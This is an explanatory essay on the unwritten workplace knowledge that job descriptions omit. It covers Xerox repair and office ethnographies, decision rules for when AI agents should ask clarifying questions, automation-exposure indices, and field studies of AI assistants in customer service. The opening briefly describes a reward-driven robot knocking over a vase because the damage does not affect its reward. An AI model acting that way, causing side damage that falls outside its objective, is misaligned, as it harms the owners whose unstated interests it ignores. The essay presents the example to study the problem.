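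The main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase does not affect its reward. A person hired on the same terms walks around the vase. She knows that courts, custom and shared norms add implied terms to her contract, and that she could lose money, her reputation or her self-respect if she broke it.

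A rule about vases would not be enough, because if the boxes contained equipment for treating trauma patients, most people would want her to hurry and ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe her common sense as an ability to predict what her community would condemn, and argue that machines will need a similar ability.

Language models have since learned many of these unstated norms from text. A current model would usually recognise that the owner wants to keep the vase, so the robot example is a poor guide to how such a model handles an everyday instruction. A new employee learns the firm's norms, such as the finance team's dislike of refunds coded "other", from her colleagues' reactions. She also has reasons to follow them, since she could lose her job or feel ashamed if she didn't. An agent might know a norm and still give it too little weight, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield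 want designers to penalise machines for actions a community would judge wrong.

They also apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to machines. If designers can easily reward a self-driving car for speed but can't reliably reward it for cooperating with other drivers, they may need to weaken the reward for speed.

### When an agent should ask

When norms and background knowledge leave an instruction unclear, an agent can send a clarification request. Let p be the chance that its best guess is wrong, D the damage a wrong guess would do and k the cost of asking. Acting on the guess costs p × D on average, while asking costs k if the person answers correctly. The agent should therefore ask when

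p × D > k

A manager might tell an agent to "sort out the grinder refund" without saying whether she means a full refund or store credit. The agent thinks there is an 80% chance that she wants a full refund. The wrong choice would cost $15 in corrections and apologies, while asking would take two minutes of the manager's time, or $1.50 at $45 an hour. The expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × $15 = $3, so the agent should ask. If it were 95% sure, the expected loss would be only $0.75, and it should go ahead without asking. But if the order were for a café's espresso machine and a mistake would cost $300, an agent that was 95% sure should still ask, because the expected loss would be $15.

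*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version from decision theory. The agent estimates how well it would do after each possible answer, averages those estimates and subtracts how well it expects to do by acting now. It asks the question if the difference exceeds the penalty for asking. The paper tests this rule on tasks that include guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease and shopping online. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. In one series of tests, it did worse than simpler methods when the penalty was very high, and at the highest penalty it did worse than never asking, so a model that follows the rule can still ask too much.

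The simple rule also assumes the answer is right. If the person gives a wrong answer with probability q, the agent should ask only when (p − q) × D > k. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember their users' preferences, proves an equivalent result for choices between accepting and rejecting something. If the manager's answers are wrong 5% of the time, asking about the grinder still saves 0.15 × $15 = $2.25, which is more than the question costs. But if she hasn't decided what she wants, her answer may be little better than the agent's guess. If q is 18%, asking saves only $0.30, too little to justify the question. The agent may then learn more by showing her two drafts.

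A draft also makes mistakes cheaper. If the manager can correct a proposed refund with one click before any money moves, a wrong guess might cost $1, and the agent should propose the full refund. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that takes later corrections into account and often finds that a question would add nothing. They also found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions at higher reasoning effort, so more reasoning alone didn't teach them when to ask.

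A question's value also depends on when the agent asks it, because a wrong guess does more harm once the agent has built other work on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that theories of this kind all predict this dependence on timing.

The agent may also be able to find the answer in the firm's records. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model how long it should keep looking. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success, which falls to about 21% for the next search after one failure and about 14% after two. Each failure makes it more likely that nobody recorded the answer, so at some point asking becomes a better choice than searching again.

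Wang and colleagues also show that an agent can't judge whether to ask a question by looking only at its own task. If one manager supervises ten agents, each agent's question delays her answers to the others. Whether an agent should ask then depends on all the waiting questions, including how urgent each task is and whether its agent has other work to do in the meantime.

### Gaps the agent does not notice

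All these calculations use the agent's own estimate of the chance that it is wrong. In the earlier refund example, the parcel arrived 32 days ago according to the courier's early scan. Suppose that in half of such cases the parcel actually arrived within the last 30 days, and that a wrongful refusal costs the shop $60. The expected damage is $30, twenty times the cost of a question. But the agent has no reason to doubt the date, so it puts the chance of error at zero and refuses the refund. Higher stakes wouldn't make it ask, because it would still calculate an expected damage of zero.

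The more elaborate methods don't remove this problem. Dong and colleagues give the agent a set of things the user might want, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose them. In both cases, the agent can't estimate the value of asking about a possibility that isn't on the list. Wang and colleagues assume the agent already knows what information it lacks. Simon's architect had the same difficulty with requirements that stayed dormant.

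A firm can estimate the chance of error by auditing decisions the agent was sure about. If 8% of its confident refusals turned out to be wrong, the expected damage would be 0.08 × $60 = $4.80 per refusal, enough to justify a $1.50 check. The agent still couldn't ask about the courier, because it wouldn't know the courier was the problem. It could only pass each refusal to a reviewer who might notice the problem. Once a reviewer mentions the early scans, the agent can look for them in the parcel's history and ask about the doubtful ones.

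## Workplace studies of work that job descriptions leave out

The coffee grinder case is invented, but since the late 1970s researchers have watched real office and repair workers and compared what they did with the written accounts of their jobs. Much of the best-known research came from Xerox, whose Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) employed anthropologists alongside computer scientists.

### Photocopier repair at Xerox

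Julian Orr, an anthropologist at PARC, studied the technicians who serviced Xerox's photocopiers in the 1980s and described their work in *Talking about Machines* (1996). In *Design by Anecdote*, Orr and Crowfoot (1992) report that Xerox officially held that technicians needed only to read and use hand tools, because the service manual would direct everything else. The manual set out decision trees, in which the technician ran a test and, depending on the result, turned to another page or replaced a part. In *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine*, Brand traces this style of manual to the end of the Vietnam War, when the supply of military-trained technicians dried up and Xerox planned to hire less skilled people. The procedures didn't explain the reasons for the tests or include anything technicians had learned on the job.

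Orr found that technicians tried to work out what each test was for. One began a visit by going through the customer's bin, because the discarded copies often showed a different fault from the one the customer had reported. Customers caused about half the problems, for instance by loading paper with the curl facing the wrong way, so technicians also taught them how to use the machine and describe its faults.

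Technicians learned about new faults mainly by telling each other what Orr called war stories. One was about the dicorotrons, four parts that control the electrical fields used in copying. A short circuit in a dicorotron used to burn out a circuit board. Xerox introduced a new board that survived, but the machine now shut down and displayed the code E053, which had many possible causes. The manual's entry for E053 listed components to replace but didn't mention dicorotrons. If a technician kept restarting the machine, it might eventually display a second code, F066, whose entry did lead to the dicorotrons. The man who told the story had spent four hours with a colleague finding this out, and anyone who heard it could skip the search.

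Stories also helped with faults nobody had seen before. Two technicians who were stuck would recall similar cases and compare them with the machine in front of them. Orr and Crowfoot point out that a story includes the circumstances of the original fault, which helps the listener judge whether the story's lesson applies.

The E053 story is undocumented knowledge rather than tacit knowledge, since the technician could put it into words. Piore says that workplace narratives in general are clearly not tacit. PARC later built a database called Eureka in which technicians recorded such tips. Brand reports that in an early French trial, 40 technicians who used it had about 10% lower parts costs and service times after two months than 40 similar technicians who didn't. Technicians could therefore write down much of what the manual lacked, though they may find it harder to write down how they decide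 which old story resembles a strange new fault.

PARC had already tried to automate diagnosis. In 1991, after several years of development, it showed technicians an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. They found it ingenious but not very useful, because it covered only common faults that they already knew how to fix.

In 1991, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid used Orr's research to distinguish canonical practice, work as the organisation officially describes it, from noncanonical practice, work as people actually do it. They argued that firms rely on the official version when they try to improve work, and so overlook what employees learn and invent together.

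At Xerox, the official description of the job also gave employees a reason to hide the work it left out. Managers defined good service as uniform service, which meant following the manual. One technician never wrote notes in his manual in case inspectors saw them, and kept his tips for difficult faults on a separate sheet. An AI agent trained on Xerox's manuals and inspection records would have missed that sheet.

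Orr's evidence is strongest on difficult repairs. Technicians didn't tell stories about routine ones, so the stories can't show what share of service calls needed more than the manual.

### Office work seen from a distance

Accounting has more explicit rules than photocopier repair, which makes it a harder test of the claim that written procedures are incomplete. In 1979 the anthropologist Lucy Suchman recorded two people in an accounting office trying to settle an overdue invoice. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) first sets out the official procedure in seven steps. The office files a copy of the purchase order, matches it with the delivery record and the supplier's invoice, checks the details, pays, and files everything together.

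In this case the purchase order was missing. The delivery record showed that all eight items had arrived, but the files showed payment for only items 3 and 8. The supplier said the overdue invoice, for items 6 and 7, was the last one, which left items 1, 2, 4 and 5 unexplained. The clerk then noticed that the invoice for item 8 was marked page 2. It listed three units for $156 but charged $117 in tax, far too much for those goods alone. She concluded that a lost first page had covered the other four items and that the office had already paid for them. Her supervisor told her to pay the overdue invoice and ask the supplier for the missing page.

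The procedure specifies what the finished file should contain, but not how to reconstruct it when part is missing. Once the missing page arrived, the file would look as if the seven steps had gone smoothly, so a system trained on such files would learn nothing about how the page was found.

Suchman regards the gap as permanent, because no procedure can specify how to apply it in every case, and concludes that fully automating such work is neither possible nor desirable. *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) extends her argument to plans in general, treating a plan as a resource people use while acting rather than a program that determines what they do. Her evidence supports the claim that the gap is permanent better than it supports her conclusion about automation. The clerk explained her reasoning aloud, so little of it was tacit, and a current AI agent with access to the same papers could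 plausibly spot the page number and the odd tax. It would need permission to search the files and call the supplier, which the seven steps don't mention.

Managers may not know about the work that job descriptions leave out. *Reflections on a Work-Oriented Design Project* (Blomberg, Suchman and Trigg, 1994) describes a law firm whose staff indexed documents, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, for large lawsuits. A senior attorney told the researchers that, ideally, the firm would hire chimpanzees to type in the sender, recipient and date.

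The staff received boxes of loose pages and had to decide where each document began and ended. They couldn't rely on paper clips, so they had to understand each page well enough to tell whether it belonged with the next. If someone had written an agreement on one day, signed it on another and faxed it on a third, they had to choose the date most useful to a lawyer searching the index later. The firm's senior managers were meanwhile considering closing the operation and sending the work to the Philippines to save money.

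According to AcaWiki's *Making work visible*, a summary of her 1995 article, Suchman's explanation is that work looks simpler to people who are further from it in the organisation or in social position. The law firm study fits this, although Blomberg and colleagues openly hoped to improve the indexers' standing. The study shows that indexing took judgement, but it didn't compare the indexers' accuracy with a cheaper supplier's, so it leaves open whether that judgement was scarce.

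The lawyers depended on unwritten knowledge too. To avoid drafting contracts from scratch, they walked the corridors asking who had written something similar. Many went to one colleague who kept hundreds of model documents and could say which clauses protected a lender. The researchers built him a searchable electronic version of part of his collection. A visiting attorney said he wanted one too, but with his colleague's files in it.

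### Telephone operators

Telephone companies studied their operators closely because small savings on each call added up. John (1990), in *Extensions of GOMS Analyses to Expert Performance*, modelled operators who helped with long-distance and other assisted calls. GOMS breaks an expert's task into goals, small actions, procedures and rules for choosing between procedures, so that a designer can predict how quickly someone will work on new equipment. Such models describe the operator mainly as the user of a workstation, but in interviews operators seldom mentioned the workstation. They talked about balancing the customer's needs against the pressure to keep calls short.

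In *Telephone Operators as Knowledge Workers*, Muller, Carr and colleagues (1995) worked with operators at the American telephone company US WEST to analyse directory assistance calls, in which a customer asks for a number. They concluded that much of the conversation was knowledge work. A caller may misspell a name, or know a business only by what it sells, and the operator has to turn the request into something the database can find.

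*Telephone Operators*, the official published task list for the occupation, partly covers this work. It includes suggesting alternative spellings, locations or listing formats to callers who lack details. It can't specify which alternative to try first, because the best choice might depend on local place names or on how the caller pronounces the surname. Its main tasks also leave out repairing incomplete records and finding the right colleague, which service staff have to do much as the accounting clerk and the lawyers did.

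### Working to rule

Employees sometimes protest by following written rules exactly, which is called a work-to-rule. If the rules covered the whole job, this would not reduce output. In April 1972, British railway unions told their members to follow the rule book strictly, which badly disrupted train services. The government took the unions to court, and in *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF* (ASLEF is the train drivers' union) the Court of Appeal held that the action broke the employees' contracts. One judge reasoned that employees must not follow instructions in a wholly unreasonable way that disrupts the business. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say people bring unwritten terms of this kind to their contracts.

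The disruption doesn't show how much the work depended on unwritten knowledge, because it also had other causes. The unions banned overtime and work on rest days, which would have reduced services even with a perfect rule book. Staff also had reason to choose the slowest reading of each rule, because they wanted to cause delays. Some rules may have been safety precautions that managers normally allowed staff to skip, in which case part of the lost output came from working more safely.

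When a decision tree ran out, the Xerox manual's final instruction was to replace the machine. PARC researchers quoted by Brand thought that technicians who obeyed it would have "drained Xerox of customers", though this was an opinion and not a measured result. The Xerox case is closer than a labour dispute to the situation of an AI agent, which would follow the manual without any wish to cause trouble.

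### Scoring occupations from task lists

Estimates of how much AI could affect an occupation usually start from written descriptions of its tasks. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reviews several methods that use O*NET, the US government's occupational database. Michael Webb compared the wording of tasks with the wording of patents. Eloundou and colleagues had people and the language model GPT-4 classify tasks by whether access to such a model could halve the time they take, and estimated that 19% of American workers could see at least half of their tasks affected. The methods often give different results. Webb's scores have a correlation of only 0.31 with those Edward Felten and colleagues based on AI benchmarks.

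A typical score for an occupation is a weighted average:

E = Σ(wᵢ × eᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here eᵢ is the exposure of task i, and wᵢ is its weight. A task missing from the list appears in neither sum, so it cannot affect the result.

Suppose an occupation has ten listed tasks of equal weight, with an average exposure of 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 2. If the job also includes two unlisted tasks that software cannot do, the true average is 16/12, or about 1.33. If software could do both of them easily, the true average would be 20/12, or about 1.67. Omitting tasks can make the score too high or too low, and it is impossible to tell which from the list alone.

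Pauli Pakarinen and Ruthanne Huising, who study professions, object to such forecasts more broadly in *What AI Can't Know?* (*Journal of Management Studies*). They argue that the forecasts treat expertise as something a person has, whereas studies of professionals find that it depends on relationships, such as a lawyer's familiarity with a particular court. They add that this expertise won't appear in training data. That is less true where people deal with each other by email or chat.

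### An index that includes tacit knowledge

Schaal, an economist at the London School of Economics, tried to include tacit knowledge directly in an index of how easily tasks can be automated. The index, released in October 2025, uses three language models to score about 19,000 O*NET tasks on four features. These are how much trained workers differ in performance, how much digital data exists, how much tacit knowledge the task needs, and how large an advantage the human brain has. Each feature is scored 0, 1 or 2, where 2 means easiest to automate, so a high score for tacit knowledge means the task needs little of it.

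| Score | Tacit knowledge needed | Who usually does the task | Example given to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | Senior professionals with years of experience | Inspecting event facilities against a customer's requirements |
| 1 | Moderate | Mid-level professionals | Coordinating catering, transport and other services for an event |
| 2 | Minimal | Entry-level workers following clear procedures | Entering data from paper forms into spreadsheets |

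The index averages the four features, then averages across tasks, giving double weight to those that O*NET calls core. Management, science and technical occupations scored as most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least exposed. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed overall, but also to need more tacit knowledge. The results correlated at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, even though the instructions to the models were quite different.

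Averaging the four scores lets high scores on the other features offset a low score on tacit knowledge. A task that scores 2 on the other three features and 0 on tacit knowledge averages 1.5 out of 2, which makes it look highly automatable. If tacit knowledge is a barrier, its score should cap the total.

A bigger problem is that seniority stands in for tacit knowledge. The instructions ask whether entry-level workers usually do the task or whether it takes years of training. But long training can consist largely of learning codified knowledge, as in tax law, while a newly hired service representative may rely on tacit skill to recognise that a customer is embarrassed. Using seniority also makes the link with pay hard to interpret, because senior people usually earn more whatever kind of knowledge they have.

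The method is also circular, because the models must assess tacit knowledge from the task description alone, and that text omits it. Entering data from completed forms, the example given of minimal tacit knowledge, may well be routine. But the senior attorney described indexing loose legal papers in almost the same terms, and a model given his description would probably have classed that work as routine too.

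Schaal found that the models' ratings differed less on tacit knowledge than on the other features. This agreement is weak evidence, because all three models were given the same short sentence and were trained on similar text. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated many occupations with "technician" in the title as much more exposed than the others did, apparently because of the word itself. Human raters would have the same problem if they had only the task list. People who had watched the work could judge better, though studying 19,000 tasks that way would be very expensive.

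### Unseen work that a firm could eliminate

Some unlisted work is not worth preserving. The law firm's indexers originally wrote their codes on paper forms for colleagues to type into the database. Under pressure to cut costs, they began entering the codes directly. Complete electronic invoices from the supplier would have made the accounting clerk's search unnecessary. The Xerox technicians needed the E053 story only because the machine displayed a misleading code, which the company could have corrected.

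An automated process doesn't have to reproduce work of this kind, so a study that counts every unwritten skill as an obstacle will overstate the difficulty of automation. But managers can mistake useful work for waste. When Xerox's managers learned from Orr how much the technicians talked to each other, some suggested saving money by cutting back on the socialising, although technicians learned about new faults from these conversations.

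The order of these changes also matters. If Xerox had automated its repairs before correcting the code, the software would have followed the entry for E053 and replaced the listed components, and the machine would have kept crashing.

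## Field experiments with AI assistants in customer service

Xerox's technicians shared what they knew by telling stories and, later, by typing tips into a database. A company that helps customers by chat already has a transcript of every conversation, so it can instead train a language model on the transcripts and have it suggest replies to everyone on the team. The best representatives don't have to explain how they work, since the model learns from examples of what they wrote. Studies measuring the effects of such assistants in three companies come closer than any others to testing whether AI can pick up tacit knowledge and pass it on.

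### An assistant trained on the best representatives' chats

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 representatives who gave technical support for a large software company. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered questions from small American businesses about matters such as payroll and account access. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong.

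An outside firm built the assistant on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The firm trained the model further on past chats, along with records of whether the representative solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. It wanted the model to learn habits that are hard to describe, such as when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer. During a chat, the assistant showed the representative suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents, and she could use, edit or ignore them. The assistant made no suggestions on topics for which it had too few examples.

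The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, because it had a limited budget and only two people to run the training sessions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare the change in each representative's results after she got the assistant with the change over the same months among representatives without it. Managers decided who got it first, so the comparison is weaker evidence than one based on random assignment. A small pilot that chose people at random produced similar gains, but the records of its control group were missing, so the researchers used other staff for comparison.

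With the assistant, a representative solved 0.30 more problems per hour than the earlier average of 1.97, a rise of 15%. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and people handled more of them at once. The share of chats that ended with the problem solved rose from 82% by only 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance, and customer satisfaction barely moved. (The 2023 version of the paper gave the average gain as 14%.)

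The gains went mainly to less skilled and newer staff. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 36% for representatives in the bottom fifth for skill, but made no significant difference for those in the top fifth. New staff who had the assistant from their first day were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that took new staff without it eight to ten months to reach. For the most skilled representatives, customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved fell with the assistant by small but statistically significant amounts.

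### Whether the novices learned from the experts

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked the text of the chats for signs that novices were learning what experts knew, since a tool could also speed novices up just by saving them typing. They converted the text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the assistant, the writing of the most and least skilled representatives had a similarity of 0.55, which stayed steady over time. With the assistant, it rose to 0.61. One person's writing in different months had a similarity of only 0.67, so the assistant closed about half the gap between experts and novices on this measure. The least skilled representatives changed their writing most, which suggests that they moved towards the experts rather than the reverse.

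This evidence is suggestive at best, as the researchers acknowledge, partly because the text could also change if customers asked different questions. Similarity would also rise if everyone pasted in the same stock phrases. One of the assistant's suggestions, "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", takes little expertise to write.

Outages of the assistant provide better evidence. When its suggestions were unavailable, representatives who had been using it still finished chats about 15% to 25% faster than before they first got it. The improvement was larger for those who had used it longer. It appeared among representatives who had followed many suggestions from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Those who followed the suggestions seem to have learned something they could use without the assistant. But outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the researchers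 could measure only how long these chats took, not whether they solved the customer's problem.

The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems. Payroll, tax and account access made up half of all chats, and representatives handled these about 10% faster with the assistant. The gain was 14% for less common topics and 11% for the rarest tenth of chats. Even a novice can reset a password, so help with common problems adds little, while the model's training data had too few examples of the rarest problems for it to help much. For moderately rare problems, the data included many cases that any one representative had not seen. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues held a topic's overall frequency constant, the assistant cut handling time by 15% on the problems a representative saw least often and by 10% on those she saw most often.

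Some of that gain may not come from tacit knowledge. The assistant also supplied links to technical documents, which are codified knowledge, and the researchers suggest that these were particularly useful when a representative would otherwise have to search. The researchers also did not compare the assistant with a version that gave no extra weight to top performers' chats. The study therefore shows that novices gained from a model trained on the company's conversations, but not how much of the gain came from the experts.

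The size of the effect is also dated because GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, which can write a tactful reply or diagnose a common software fault without training on a company's data. A newer assistant might help experts too, or help novices by more than 15%.

### Access and use at Alibaba

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested an assistant on work closer to the coffee grinder case. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 representatives with less than a year in the job, who handled refunds, exchanges and similar requests on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an assistant based on its own language models. At the start of a chat, the assistant suggested what the problem was and how to solve it. The representative could send the suggestion with one click, edit it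 or ignore it.

Chance determined who had the assistant, but representatives decided when to use it, and they did so in only 21.5% of chats. Simply comparing chats with and without its suggestions would be misleading, because people with lower customer ratings used it more. Ni and colleagues therefore estimated two effects. The effect of access compares everyone who was offered the assistant with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. The effect of use applies to the people who used the assistant because they had been offered it:

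effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in the rate of use

Access to the assistant raised the average daily rate of use by 25.4 percentage points and cut the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 8.2%. Going from no use to use in every chat would therefore cut that time by an estimated 0.082 ÷ 0.254, or about 32%. This calculation assumes that the assistant had no effect on people who ignored it. Consistent with this, the results of those who never used it did not change significantly.

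| Outcome | Before the experiment or on average | Effect of access | Effect of use in every chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contacts within three days | 38% | no change | no change |

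The paper estimates effects on the logarithm of time and treats the coefficients as percentage changes, which slightly overstates large reductions. The reported 32.3% reduction is closer to 28%.

Representatives with access to the AI assistant worked a little faster, and customers liked the service more. But access is unlikely to have changed the rate at which customers came back with the same problem by more than about half a percentage point in either direction.

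Ni and colleagues attribute the unchanged rate of repeat contacts to Alibaba's rules. Standard procedures determined which solutions representatives could offer, and the assistant didn't give them any new authority. If this explanation is right, the unchanged rate doesn't show that the assistant failed to pass on knowledge, because even a perfectly informed representative might have been unable to do more. In the grinder case, knowing that the supervisor is lenient helps only if the representative can ask her for an exception.

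Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, found a similar limit at a subscription company. During 2021 the company gave its representatives an AI tool that suggested replies, with randomly varied starting dates. The study covers 256,934 conversations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, 138 representatives took part and replied 22% faster with the tool. Their messages also showed more empathy. Customers who wanted to cancel a subscription ended the chat in a noticeably better mood, but the mood of customers repeating an earlier complaint improved little. Their complaints came from faults such as recurring delivery problems, which a better reply could not fix.

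The tool again helped newer representatives more. Its effect on reply times was about a third larger for representatives with less than 190 days on the job than for those with more. Customers' mood clearly improved with the newer group, while the smaller improvement with the longer-serving group could have been due to chance. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that having the tool was worth nearly five months of experience.

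Fast replies could also do harm. Many customers had first dealt with a chatbot, and if it had misunderstood them, a very fast reply from a person made them suspect they were still talking to a machine. Slower replies improved their mood. Representatives used fewer of the tool's suggestions in these conversations, perhaps because they sensed that a fast reply would make customers suspicious. Zhang and Narayandas note that the representatives may instead have lost confidence in AI after seeing the chatbot fail.

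### The best-rated fifth at Alibaba

Ni and colleagues also divided the representatives into fifths by their customer ratings from before the experiment. The table shows the effect of access on each group.

| Earlier customer ratings | Chats in which they used the assistant | Change in rating | Change in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | +0.81 | 0.0 points |
| Second fifth | 25.3% | +0.19 | −0.1 points |
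| Middle fifth | 21.9% | +0.08 | −0.2 points |
| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | −0.02 | −0.3 points |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

The change in ratings is statistically significant for every quintile except the fourth. The change in repeat contacts is significant only for the top quintile, which got worse on both measures.

The researchers think the assistant disrupted how representatives in the highest fifth handled several chats at once. Representatives at Alibaba typically had two or three open at a time. With the assistant, those in the highest fifth spent about a quarter more time away from a given chat, although the evidence for this figure is weak. They also took longer to reply late in a chat, after the assistant had finished making suggestions. Most of the extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes, as one would expect if customers felt the representative had left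 them waiting or ended the chat too soon.

Other explanations fit less well. The highest-rated representatives used the assistant less than half as often as the lowest-rated, so they didn't rely on it too heavily. Its diagnoses matched the final record of the problem about equally often for both groups. The highest-rated also didn't spend longer deciding whether to accept a suggestion. But the researchers did not randomly vary how people divided their attention, so they present disruption as the most likely cause, not a proven one. They also don't establish why an assistant that works at the start of a chat would disrupt only the highest-rated representatives.

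These differences may also be overstated. Only about 15% of customers leave a rating, so some representatives will land in the lowest or highest fifth by luck, and the average ratings of both groups would drift back towards the overall average without any assistant. Among representatives who had the assistant, average ratings in the lowest fifth rose by 0.80, almost exactly the 0.81 that the researchers attribute to access. Similar representatives without the assistant would probably have improved somewhat too, which should have made the estimated effect smaller than the raw rise. The researchers report adjusting for each person and each day, but not for how each fifth would have changed anyway. Some of the gain at the bottom and the loss at the top may therefore be this drift. Drift is a less likely explanation for the slower replies and the extra repeat contacts, because the researchers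 did not use those measures to form the groups.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues faced the same problem and checked whether the best workers fell back towards the average. They found no strong sign of this in their raw figures, which don't separate the assistant's effect from other changes over time. In those figures, workers at all skill levels solved more problems per hour after getting the assistant.

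### What the assistants captured and what they missed

Together, the studies are good evidence that AI learned part of what experienced staff knew. Nobody interviewed the software company's best representatives or wrote down their methods, yet newcomers with the assistant performed as well after two months as those without it did after six or more. Some of them kept part of the gain when the assistant broke down. The skills included knowing when to ask a question and how to reassure someone, which experts find hard to explain. These results would be very surprising if tacit knowledge could pass only from person to person over months of shared work.

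They also fit the view that the experts had something the assistant couldn't supply. Each expert knows only some of what the others know, so each should have gained something from a model that had learned everything from all of them. Yet the assistant didn't significantly change how many problems the top fifth of agents at the software company solved per hour. That could be because they needed little help, but this makes it harder to explain why the quality of their work fell. If an expert's work gets worse when she follows suggestions, her own replies were presumably better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that some experts accepted an adequate suggestion to save the effort of writing a better reply, and they found that experts followed more suggestions over time.

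These two views are compatible, because the assistant could have learned the common parts of good service and missed the rest. It is harder to tell whether the experts' losses came from the content of the suggestions or from the interruption. If the suggestions were worse than the experts' own replies, the experts had knowledge the model lacked. The Alibaba researchers believe the assistant merely distracted the experts, in which case the losses aren't evidence of missing knowledge and a better screen layout might prevent them. A firm could test this by having senior staff compare experts' own replies with the suggested ones without knowing which were which.

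The Alibaba result is weaker evidence about expertise because most of the workers had been in the job for four or five months. Even among the top-rated fifth, few were experts in the sense that the Xerox technicians were.

Any knowledge the experts held back was not necessarily tacit. Managers at the software company met each representative weekly and might explain the fix for a new bug or a change in tax rules. Such facts are easy to write down, but a model trained on last year's chats would not contain them. The company kept training the assistant on its top performers' chats, so it relied on those workers to keep finding new solutions. If they increasingly accept the assistant's suggestions instead, their chats will contain fewer new solutions for training later versions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline in the assistant during their study, which covered only the early period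 of use.

In all three companies, a person decided what to send. Representatives at the software company followed 38% of the suggestions, and those at Alibaba used the assistant in about a fifth of chats. The measured gains therefore come from the model's suggestions combined with people's choices about which to use. They are good evidence about whether knowledge can pass from some workers to others through a model, but only indirect evidence about whether the model could do the job alone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the software company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. That saving comes from making people faster and doesn't require the AI to answer any customer by itself.

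### When the AI answered the customer

Alibaba tried a more independent system in August 2024. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 Taobao representatives, some of whom supervised an AI agent that dealt with customers directly. The agent handled only standardised problems, which accounted for about 6% of all chats. Representatives could take over at any time, and monitoring software called them in if it detected a frustrated customer or a problem beyond the agent's abilities.

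In these standardised chats, the new arrangement cut average length by about a sixth and did not significantly change repeat contacts, but ratings fell by 0.41 points. The researchers then compared chats that the AI agent started with similar ones that people handled throughout.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Repeat contacts | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | no significant change | −0.86 |
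| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent | 44.1% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The representative stepped in first | 12.3% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

When the agent finished a chat alone, customers were no more likely to return with the same problem than if a person had helped them, but they rated the service much lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent's way of communicating lowered the ratings. Customers may also have disliked dealing with a machine, as some did in the subscription company's chats. The comparison probably makes the agent look better on repeat contacts than it was, since it finished alone only the chats that turned out not to need human help. The researchers matched chats on features such as the customer and the type of problem, but they couldn't match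 them on difficulties that emerged only during the conversation.

The agent's weaknesses in 2024 are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the timing of the takeovers may be more lasting evidence of what people contributed. Monitoring software usually flagged frustration late, when the customer was already annoyed, and representatives who took over after these alerts put in less effort than in other takeovers. Representatives who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier, often at the first signs of frustration, and their customers were less likely to come back. Spotting those signs is much like recognising embarrassment in a four-line message about a coffee grinder. But these representatives chose which chats to take over, and they may have picked the ones that looked easiest to rescue.

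## Companies that automated customer service and brought people back

Alibaba's AI agent handled about 6% of chats, with people ready to take over. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets online shoppers pay later or in instalments, gave AI most of its customer service chats. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia gave its use of a voice bot as a reason for cutting jobs. Klarna and the bank later brought people back. They mostly cited quality and workload, though commentators often say the companies discovered that their staff had knowledge the software lacked.

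### What Klarna claimed in 2024

In February 2024 Klarna announced that its new assistant, which ran on OpenAI's models, had been answering customers for a month. OpenAI's promotional page, *Klarna*, repeats the company's figures. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and was doing "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". Customers rated it as highly as human agents and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Repeat contacts fell by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024.

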